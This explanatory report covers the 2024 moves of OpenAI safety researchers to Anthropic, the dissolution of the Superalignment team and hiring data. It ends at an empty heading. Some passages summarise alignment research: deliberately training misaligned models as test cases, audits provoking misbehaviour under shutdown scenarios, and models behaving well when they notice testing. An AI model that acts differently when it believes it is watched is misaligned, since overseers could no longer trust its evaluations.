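# The 2024 move of OpenAI safety researchers to Anthropic and what it signals

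## What was OpenAI's Superalignment team, and why was it dissolved?

In 2024 several researchers who had worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, joined its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Jan Leike moved in May, John Schulman in August and Durk Kingma in October. Because Leike had just publicly accused OpenAI of letting safety slip, the moves could be read as insiders' judgement of which company takes the risks of AI more seriously. How far that reading is right depends first on what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike had helped to lead.

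OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, now its president, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Its stated goal is to build, for everyone's benefit, artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most human work. Research on that scale is expensive, and OpenAI later added a for-profit arm, with Microsoft as its main early backer. In 2021, a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose. They included Dario Amodei, who had run research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela. Both companies train and sell some of the most capable AI models in the world, and they compete for customers and for the same small pool of researchers. Staff had moved between them before 2024.

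### What the team set out to do

Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced the Superalignment team, which would work on the hardest part of that problem, controlling AI smarter than humans. Leike, then head of alignment, and Sutskever, then chief scientist, would lead the team together, and they aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. Their test of success included evidence strong enough to convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

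The team started from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method at the time. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated well. The method depends on raters being able to tell good work from bad. Once a model writes programs or proofs that no human can follow, the ratings no longer provide much information, and a model could earn high marks for work that only looks right.

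The team had three main lines of work:

- Scalable oversight covers methods that help people, often with AI assistance, to judge AI work too hard for them to check unaided. One model might list the likely bugs in a long program that another model wrote, so that a human reviewer knows where to look.
- Weak-to-strong generalization means training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels and measuring how far it surpasses that supervisor. A small model might label a set of questions, with some mistakes, and researchers would then see whether a large model trained on those labels answers more of them correctly than its teacher did.
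- Automated alignment research means using AI systems to do alignment research, for instance having a model design and run experiments on whether another model conceals what it is doing.

In the second, the small model stands in for the human and the large one for a future system that humans can no longer supervise, so researchers can study the problem before such a system exists. The third was the goal of the whole plan. Leike and Sutskever wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale up its work with vast amounts of compute, the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. They also planned to search models automatically for bad behaviour and to deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods would detect the misalignment.

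Much of this continued older work. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that Leike's previous alignment team had already been using human feedback to train models, and training models to assist human evaluators and do alignment research. Leike said most of that team joined the new one. The rank of the new team's leaders and the promise of resources were new.

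### The 20% pledge

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount". The promise didn't specify how much compute OpenAI would provide each year or who would receive it.

"Secured to date" fairly clearly refers to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge of a fifth would not grow as the company acquired more. If OpenAI's total doubled, the pledge would equal a tenth of the new total.

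It was unclear when OpenAI had to provide the computing power it had pledged. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation published in May 2024, quotes one person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the figure. According to that person, the promise could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for a total of 20%, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the third reading, OpenAI would owe between 14% and 17% of its July 2023 compute in the final year, which runs to July 2027. Because the team existed for only ten months, it would have been entitled to a fifth of that compute under the first reading and almost none under the third.

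The pledge was for work on a research problem, and the new team was the main but not the only group working on it. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said in the same passage that it expected many teams to contribute. A year later, the company described the pledge more broadly. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 and asked, as the first of twelve questions, whether OpenAI would honour its commitment. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it would, and NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* reports that he described the pledge as one for safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon added that OpenAI had always meant it for safety work throughout the company and not for one team. In a post of 1 August, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*,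 Altman described it as being for "safety efforts across the entire company".

Kwon had a point about the single team, but the rest of the restatement is hard to reconcile with the original text. There, OpenAI promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described the new work as an addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Counting those existing efforts towards the 20% would make the promise easier to keep.

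### What the team received

Kahn's account relies on about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team. They said that the team's compute never came near 20%, and that its regular quarterly allocations were far below that level. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, which was extra capacity for projects that came up between quarterly reviews. The sources said that executives routinely rejected the team's flex requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published a weak-to-strong study in December 2023, but one source said that the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions.

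The claim that the team never had anything close to 20% would show that OpenAI broke its pledge only under the first reading. A team that received the full 5% a year would not have been close to 20% either, and Kahn gives no figure for what the team did get. The refused requests are more informative, because they show how executives ranked the team's work against other uses of the same chips, whatever the pledge meant. The sources had reason to stay anonymous, since some feared for their jobs and others feared losing equity they had already earned, which OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk. But their anonymity prevents outsiders from checking how directly each of them was involved with the budget.

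William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, has given a similar account under his own name. He told a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that the team's leaders and many key researchers "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed". *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) gives no numbers, and Saunders may have been one of Fortune's sources, so his statement mainly adds a named source rather than independent evidence.

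The sources disagreed about when the shortage began, which matters for identifying its cause. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff revolted, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part, and Altman got his job back within days. Sutskever and several others who had acted against Altman left the board. Sutskever stayed on the payroll but never returned to work, and Kahn's sources denied reports that he continued to lead the team remotely.

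Five of those sources said that access to compute got worse after this crisis, which matches Leike's complaint about "the past few months". They said the team had lost the only leader with enough standing inside OpenAI to win arguments over chips. Another source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be partly true, since an early shortage can still get worse. But if the dissenting source is right, OpenAI was failing to supply the team while its chief scientist was still in favour, and the quarrel over Altman explains much less.

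Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, later testified that the board's main worry was his leadership and dealings with investors, not the safety of ChatGPT. So the crisis also shouldn't be seen as a fight between a cautious board and a reckless chief executive.

### May 2024

On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. Leike resigned the same week, and on 17 May he set out his disagreements with the leadership in posts on X. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. The team had lasted a little over ten months of its planned four years.

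Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in a joint post, thanking him and conceding that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as each new model raised the stakes. They described an approach built on rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn read this as a turn towards testing the models then in development and away from theoretical work on future ones. "Theoretical" is not quite fair to the Superalignment team, whose main published result was a set of experiments on existing models. But those experiments were meant to help answer how people could supervise a system whose work they cannot judge. Testing a model before release shows whether it is safe enough to ship, but much less about how to supervise such a system.

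On 28 May the board formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. It was led by directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Its technical members included Schulman, by then head of alignment science, who left for Anthropic before the 90 days were up. Altman's role in reviewing his own company's safety drew complaints of self-policing, and in September OpenAI turned the group into an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter.

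The immediate reason OpenAI dissolved the team was that both of its leaders had left. The underlying reason was a disagreement about how much computing power safety work justified. Executives who believe that the useful work is on the next model will tend to ration compute for a group that studies models nobody has built yet. They can believe this and still care about safety. But that position is a retreat from July 2023, when OpenAI told the public that it would do both kinds of work and that the work on future models needed a fifth of its compute.

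### Testimony and verdict in Musk v. Altman

The fate of the safety teams came up again in sworn testimony in the spring of 2026. Musk had sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, claiming they had betrayed the nonprofit to which he gave $38 million in its early years. At the trial in Oakland, California, he presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman replied that Musk had wanted to profit from the company and control it.

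Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Musk's lawyers called on 7 May, gave the testimony most relevant to the safety teams. She had worked on AGI Readiness, a separate team that studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, including the danger that a few companies would end up with most of the power. She said that during her years at OpenAI it had become less a research organisation and more a product company. OpenAI disbanded both of its long-term safety teams in 2024. The Mendocino Voice (2026), reporting her testimony, places the end of both late in the year, but Superalignment had gone by May. OpenAI gave members of Campbell's team the chance to find other posts in the company. She saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, and left. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission "without that kind of work being done".

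On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers turned to the company's best argument, its need for money. They asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous amounts of compute, of the kind OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That answer is open to challenge, because her former colleagues on Superalignment had planned to use vast amounts of compute for alignment, and somebody would have had to pay for it. Other parts of her testimony also helped the defence. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which reproduces a Business Insider report, she had supported Altman's return in November 2023 because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart, and she thought Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

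Murati testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a particular model to skip the internal board that reviews new models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). If she is right, this is more serious than a thin research budget because it concerns a safeguard OpenAI already had, but it does not show why the Superalignment team ran short of chips.

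On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found against Musk because he had missed the three-year limit for bringing his claims. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so no finding in the case confirms or rejects what Campbell and Murati said.

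A ruling on the merits would not have settled the safety question either. The claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the court would have had to decide what Altman and Brockman had promised Musk and whether they had wrongly enriched themselves, not how much alignment research a company like OpenAI should fund. The judge had told both sides to keep AI's dangers to humanity out of the argument. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, as reported in Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), though she allowed that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. Musk said he would appeal.

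## Who moved to Anthropic in 2024, and what reasons did they give?

The best evidence of why the researchers moved is their own statements, which differ. Leike blamed OpenAI when he left. Schulman, who took over much of Leike's job, denied that OpenAI was to blame. Kingma praised Anthropic but had not worked at OpenAI for six years.

### Jan Leike

Leike explained his resignation in a thread on X on 17 May 2024. Someone with access to OpenAI's internal records could check some of what he wrote, but much of the thread was opinion about what the company should be doing.

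Leike's most checkable claim was that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He wrote that for the past few months it had been "sailing against the wind" and that the research was getting harder to do. OpenAI has not published its allocations, but Saunders and Fortune's anonymous sources later described the same shortage. Leike's account was milder than theirs, as he gave no figures and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its 20% pledge.

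Leike had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research, but Quartz reported that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" before they reached a breaking point. The compute shortage of those few months may therefore have been the result of an older dispute.

In the best-known line of the thread, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which is partly fact and partly opinion. An investigator could check the claim about processes by asking which tests or reviews OpenAI had cut short to meet a launch date, but Leike named none. Murati's testimony about a model that skipped an internal review is the kind of evidence this claim needed, but it came two years later. The claim about culture is a matter of judgement, though Leike was well placed to judge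 it.

He also thought that OpenAI should spend much more of its "bandwidth" on preparing for the next generations of models. Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024) quotes his full list of priorities, which includes security, monitoring, confidentiality, societal impact and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model misbehave). Alignment is only one of the eight topics he named, which counts against the suspicion that he was simply a manager who had lost a fight over his own budget. But he didn't say how much OpenAI was spending on any of them or how much would have been enough, so the thread is unlikely to persuade a reader who trusts Altman's priorities more than Leike's.

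On 28 May Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". He wrote in the post, reproduced by Fortune (2024), that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, the three lines of work he had led under the same names at OpenAI. He evidently expected Anthropic to back this research better than OpenAI had. He did not say that Anthropic was the safer company overall, and TIME reported in a profile later that year that for Leike it was "not about which company wins".

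Leike's research at Anthropic has followed the plan he announced. On his website, he says his team aims to align an automated alignment researcher. He also adds a fourth topic, robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

He stated his later views most fully in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay he published on 22 January 2026. Early in 2025 he had been nervous enough about deception in new models to write an internal memo about it, but by the end of that year he was more optimistic than ever. His main evidence came from automated auditing, in which one model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A third model then judges the transcript. On this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude models of that May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better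 again in November.

Leike, who had left OpenAI over safety, added that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored on a par with Opus 4.5. This result is weaker than it looks, partly because a model can behave well when it has noticed that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked inside their own models to estimate how much this had inflated the scores and concluded that the effect was fairly small, but Leike said he could not speak for other companies' models. An audit of GPT-5.2 also does not test his 2024 complaint, which was about whether OpenAI was preparing for systems far beyond the current ones.

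He acknowledged that the problem he had moved to Anthropic to work on remained unsolved. He wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. In 2024 he had told TIME that the field had made good progress over the past year, particularly in scalable oversight. In 2026 he conceded that his team had spent a good part of 2025 applying it to "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of a good answer, and had made almost no progress.

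Leike thinks automated alignment research can go ahead anyway, because researchers can measure progress numerically in several parts of the field. For weak-to-strong generalization, the usual measure is the performance gap recovered. Suppose a weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 90% correctly if trained on perfect labels. If the strong model reaches 81% after training on the weak supervisor's labels, it has recovered 21 of the 30 missing points, or 70% of the gap. An AI system can test thousands of ideas against such a score without needing much taste. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the alignment team's research code and reading most of the transcripts.

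A commenter on the essay raised the good objection that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones, with nobody independent to catch them. Leike's own claim was limited in any case. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved".

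Leike wrote the essay as a member of Anthropic's alignment staff. His exact role since then is less clear, because that September Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, identified Evan Hubinger as alignment science lead.

### John Schulman

Schulman co-founded OpenAI and spent nearly nine years there. He led post-training for the model behind ChatGPT. Post-training turns a model trained on huge amounts of text into a usable assistant. After Leike left, Schulman was due to take over his position, according to The Decoder. Schulman left for Anthropic less than three months later, in August 2024.

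In his farewell message, John Schulman wrote that he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*). At Anthropic, he expected to gain new perspectives and work with people "deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". He added that he had not been short of support for alignment work at OpenAI and that this was not why he was going, and wrote that company leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

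Schulman's message is hard to reconcile with Leike's account, and he was well placed to know, since he was running alignment work when he wrote it. The two men may have been describing different things. OpenAI could have invested heavily in making its current models follow instructions, which was close to Schulman's speciality, while keeping the Superalignment team short of chips. It could also have given alignment work more resources after the bad publicity in May. Or Schulman, a founder with many friends at the company, may have been trying to be kind. His message still shows that a senior alignment researcher could prefer Anthropic without publicly endorsing Leike's charge.

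Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about five months. When his exit became public in February 2025, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Engadget that the company was sad to see him go but supported his decision "to pursue new opportunities". Schulman praised Anthropic's people and research environment and said only that he had chosen an "extremely compelling" opportunity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's brief stint at Anthropic comes to an end*. That opportunity was Mira Murati's startup, later named Thinking Machines Lab. The Wikipedia entry *John Schulman* listed him as its chief scientist in March 2026.

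Fortune's sources had linked Murati, among other executives, to the refusals of extra compute. Schulman may not have believed that account, or may not have held it against her. But his leaving Anthropic so soon to work for her makes it harder to read his arrival there as an endorsement of the company's approach to safety. His departure isn't evidence against Anthropic either, since he has never publicly criticised its safety work.

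### Durk Kingma

Kingma gave the warmest endorsement of Anthropic. "Anthropic's approach to AI development resonates significantly with my own beliefs," he wrote on X on 1 October 2024, adding that he looked forward to helping the company develop powerful AI systems responsibly. He would work mostly from the Netherlands. He is best known for co-inventing Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training, and the variational autoencoder, a type of model that learns to generate new data such as images.

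Kingma helped found OpenAI in 2015 and led its algorithms team, but he left for Google in 2018 and was still working there when Anthropic hired him. Maginative wrongly presented his move as part of "a pattern of high-profile departures from OpenAI to Anthropic", although the career history in the same article shows that he did not come directly from OpenAI. He is one of the OpenAI founders who have worked at Anthropic, but he was not among the people who left OpenAI in 2024 and did not see the dispute over Superalignment from inside the company. If his post compares Anthropic with a former employer, that employer is most likely Google.

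### How many others left, and where they went

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he quit in April 2024, gave the only public estimate of the overall losses. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 were left by August. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

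The figures are Kokotajlo's estimate and depend on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. He was by then a prominent critic of OpenAI, and he acknowledged that he could not speak to everyone's reasons. Still, he knew the people involved, and OpenAI did not offer a different number when it replied to Goldman that it was proud of its record on safe and capable systems.

Besides Leike and Sutskever, Goldman named eight people who had left: Schulman, Collin Burns, Todor Markov, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills and Yuri Burda. She does not say where they went, so her article is not evidence that they all joined Anthropic. Later reports place Burns and Markov there. Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Some of the Superalignment team stayed at OpenAI and, according to Kokotajlo, joined other groups where they could continue similar projects.

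Burns was the first author of the Superalignment team's weak-to-strong study of December 2023. He does not appear to have given a public reason for going to Anthropic. He had left Anthropic by April 2026, when the U.S. Commerce Department picked him to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced AI models. The department soon gave the job to Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, and told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that it had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post's sources, as summarized on Ben's Bites, said that the White House had pushed Burns out after four days. Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. The episode shows how closely others had come to associate Burns with Anthropic,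 though it does not explain why he left OpenAI.

### What OpenAI's exit terms did to the evidence

There may be few public explanations partly because OpenAI had been making departing staff promise not to criticise it. Its staff received much of their pay as equity, which vested in stages as they earned it. At most companies, employees keep their vested equity when they leave. OpenAI instead asked departing staff to sign a release containing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and told them that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. They could also lose it if they signed and later criticised the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed.

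Vox (2024) exposed the terms on 17 May, the day of Leike's thread. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had helped bring the practice to light. Altman apologised the next day in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then obtained company documents containing the equity provisions, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed them. His signature makes his ignorance harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that he had read every clause or knew how his staff were using the documents.

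On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. It also removed the non-disparagement language from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. A mutual provision is one in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Senior people who can negotiate their own exit terms are the most likely to have one, and their opinions would also be the most informative. OpenAI's message left another source of pressure in place, because shares in a private company are hard to sell except in sales that the company arranges, and the message did not guarantee former staff a place in those.

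Leike criticised OpenAI six days before it dropped the terms. Unless he had negotiated an exception, he was risking his equity whether or not he had signed, which is a reason to take him seriously. Schulman left after the change, so the standard agreement can't explain his politeness, though a mutual one could. Even a mutual agreement would only have required him to keep quiet about his complaints. He also praised the company's investment in alignment, so his denial should count as more than silence.

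There is very little to infer about those who said nothing, like Burns. A contented researcher would have looked the same as an angry one who wanted to protect their savings. When Kokotajlo and other current and former employees published an open letter in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found their specific charges thin and suggested that non-disparagement agreements might be why. That is possible, but the agreements themselves are not evidence that anyone had serious complaints. The same caution applies to people who leave Anthropic. An entry in the writer Gwern Branwen's *'Anthropic' directory* points to a discussion of lifelong non-disparagement agreements at Anthropic too.

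### Todor Markov's declaration

Markov eventually spoke, and his complaint centred on the exit agreements. On 11 April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Wu and Rosie Campbell, asked the court in Musk's lawsuit to accept an amicus brief, a filing in which outsiders offer a court information or arguments. They argued that OpenAI was betraying its nonprofit mission. Markov, by then a researcher at Anthropic, attached a three-page declaration.

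In it he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements. Markov took this as a sign that Altman was probably also lying about other important things, including his commitment to OpenAI's charter, which promises to put safety ahead of winning a race to AGI. Markov had come to see the charter as "a smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff and did nothing to restrain the company.

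He was working for a competitor, which is a reason for some caution. But he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His declaration is about trust in Altman and contains little about how the two companies do alignment research. OpenAI did not address the allegations directly. It replied that its nonprofit was "not going anywhere" and that its planned new structure, a public benefit corporation, was the one Anthropic already used.

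Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She found that it consisted of factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions in the motions before her. She did not decide whether Markov's account was true.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Move to Anthropic | Reason given | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led the Superalignment team | May 2024, from OpenAI | Disagreed with OpenAI's priorities; wanted to continue superalignment research | Alignment researcher at Anthropic (January 2026) |
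| John Schulman | Co-founder; alignment lead after Leike | August 2024, from OpenAI | Hands-on alignment work; denied any lack of support at OpenAI | Chief scientist, Thinking Machines Lab (March 2026) |
| Durk Kingma | Co-founder; left in 2018 | October 2024, from Google | Anthropic's approach matched his beliefs | Anthropic (October 2024) |
| Collin Burns | Superalignment researcher; left in 2024 | Date not public | None known | Left Anthropic by April 2026; briefly the choice to lead CAISI |
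| Todor Markov | Researcher; left in 2024 | By April 2025 | None known at the time; in 2025 he accused Altman of dishonesty | Researcher at Anthropic (April 2025) |

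## Do the moves reflect safety concerns, or colleagues, pay and prospects?

The three men's written statements do not settle why they moved. A researcher can sincerely want to work on alignment and also like his future colleagues and expect to get rich. At least five explanations fit the moves to Anthropic. They overlap, but each predicts a somewhat different pattern, so hiring data and later moves can help distinguish them.

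| Explanation | Who should move | When | In which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practice | Mainly safety researchers | Soon after disputes over safety | From OpenAI to Anthropic, with few going back |
| Research freedom and compute | Researchers in any field who lack chips or support | After budget refusals or new limits on publishing | To whichever company backs their work |
| Former colleagues | People who have worked together | In clusters, soon after a respected colleague moves | Wherever the colleague went, including startups |
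| Equity | Staff of every kind | Before an expected jump in share value, with exits once staff can sell | To the company whose shares have the most room to grow |
| A fast-growing employer | Staff of every kind | While hiring is fastest | From every large rival, with few leaving because most staff are new |

In Leike's case the safety and compute explanations are nearly the same, because his complaint about compute was a complaint about how OpenAI ranked safety work. They would differ only if he had been willing to join a company that was careless about safety but gave his team plenty of compute.

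Safety and friendship have also been hard to separate as motives since Anthropic's founding. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who said the seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some also cited personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early staff then came from the AI safety community. An alignment researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024 would therefore probably have had friends at Anthropic, partly because of a safety dispute several years earlier. Joining them would be weak evidence of how the two companies compared by then.

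### How much should one departure count?

Suppose someone starts at even odds that Anthropic handles safety better than OpenAI in some way that matters. A departure should change that person's mind only to the extent that it is likelier if the difference is real than if it isn't. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the difference is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

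These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a departing safety researcher has a 40% chance of publicly accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety if the difference is real, and a 10% chance if it is not. An accusation is then four times as likely if the difference is real, so starting from even odds, it raises the probability that the difference is real from 50% to 80%. Now suppose the chance of a friendly farewell is 60% if the difference is real and 50% if it is not. A friendly farewell is only 1.2 times as likely if the difference is real, so it raises the probability from 50% to about 55%.

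An accusation deserves more weight than a friendly message when it is specific and the accuser risks savings or friendships by making it. People seldom take such risks for a complaint they don't believe, and others can check a specific claim. Polite people write friendly messages whatever they think of the company, and doing so carries no risk. New employees also tend to praise their new employer, which is a reason not to give Kingma's post much weight.

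Leike had something to lose by posting his thread, and parts of it were specific. But he had not yet worked at Anthropic when he wrote it, so it was evidence about OpenAI and only indirectly about the difference between the companies. A factor of four may therefore overstate how strongly it supports a difference. If Schulman's denial was half as likely with a real difference as without one, it would lower the odds of a difference from 4:1 to 2:1, or a probability of 67%.

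Several departures count in full only if they are independent. Starting from even odds, two separate accusations, each four times as likely if the difference is real, would bring the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second person moves mainly because the first is a friend, the second move might multiply the odds by only 1.2, and the probability would be about 83%. Colleagues also sit in the same meetings and hear the same rumours, so even people who decide separately may be relying on the same information. Following a friend is still some evidence, since somebody already at Anthropic can pass on an honest account of how it works.

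Anthropic also encourages some recruits to explain why they chose it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when candidates join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. At a conference in 2024, he said he asked for a written list of reasons, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. He says openly that he wants competitors to copy the responsible practices. The request doesn't make the reasons false, because he makes it to people who already hold them. But he does not describe asking the same of recruits who came for the shares, so rivals will probably hear safety given as the reason more often than it was the deciding one. This is less of a problem for Leike's thread, which he posted eleven days before he announced his new job.

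### What the hiring data show

The most quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with its own database of careers. It reported in May 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire also measured retention, the share of employees still at a company two years after joining, which was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

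SignalFire invests in AI companies and uses its data to help them recruit. Outsiders cannot check its database. The retention figures rely on people's own LinkedIn profiles, where dates can be wrong or missing. The data also cover engineers in general, which is a bigger problem for the safety question. A later SignalFire report, *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), counts software, infrastructure, data and machine learning workers as engineers. Few of them work on alignment, and their reasons for moving may have nothing to do with it.

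Company size can also distort such comparisons. A flow ratio is the number of people moving from company A to company B divided by the number moving from B to A. In an invented example, A has 1,000 engineers and 40 leave for B, while B has 400 engineers and 5 leave for A. The flow ratio is 8 to 1. But 4% of A's engineers switched, compared with 1.25% of B's, so an engineer at A was only 3.2 times as likely to switch as one at B. The flow ratio is higher because A had 2.5 times as many engineers who could leave.

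SignalFire does not specify whether its ratios compare numbers of people or rates. "8 times more likely" sounds like a comparison of rates, which would already account for the companies' different sizes. If SignalFire counted people instead, the difference in how likely each engineer was to move was smaller than the ratio suggests, because OpenAI was the larger company.

If anger at OpenAI drove the moves, OpenAI's ratio should stand out. But DeepMind's was more lopsided, even though DeepMind reportedly used agreements to keep some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, on full pay (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). DeepMind also kept almost as many of its recruits as Anthropic did, so its staff were not fleeing. This suggests that much of the movement was due to Anthropic's appeal, not to problems specific to OpenAI. That appeal could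 still have been Anthropic's safety record, if engineers thought it better than both rivals'. But SignalFire credited researcher autonomy, flexible work and Claude's popularity among developers, and conceded that "some of that's expected" when a fashionable startup hires from a larger and older company.

The 13-point retention gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is large enough to suggest that something was wrong at OpenAI in particular, and the period included the attempt to dismiss Altman. But OpenAI's figure was close to Meta's, and the Anthropic employees in the comparison had joined by about early 2023, when the company was small and many of the people it hired believed in its mission. Such people would probably stay for a while at any company that shared their beliefs.

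Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7. DeepMind's ratio had fallen from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026. These ratios compare all hires with all departures, so they do not update SignalFire's count of moves between OpenAI and Anthropic.

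Growth alone raises a company's ratio of hires to departures. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year since 2022 and OpenAI's by about 97%. If each company lost 10% of its starting staff in a year, Anthropic would have to hire 162 people for every 10 who left to grow that fast, and OpenAI 107, giving ratios of about 16 to 1 and 11 to 1. The actual gap is much wider, so Anthropic probably did keep its researchers better, though the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios cover a single year. The exact size of the gap is doubtful because SignalFire's August 2025 report had put Anthropic and OpenAI in the same group, with both growing their engineering teams two to three times faster than they were losing people.

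Zeki also found that, of the people who left DeepMind over the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The reasons five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan included cash-heavy offers, poor morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Others felt that DeepMind had become a place to build products, and it had also made publishing harder. These reasons fit the equity and research freedom explanations well, and safety is not among them.

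### Pay and shares

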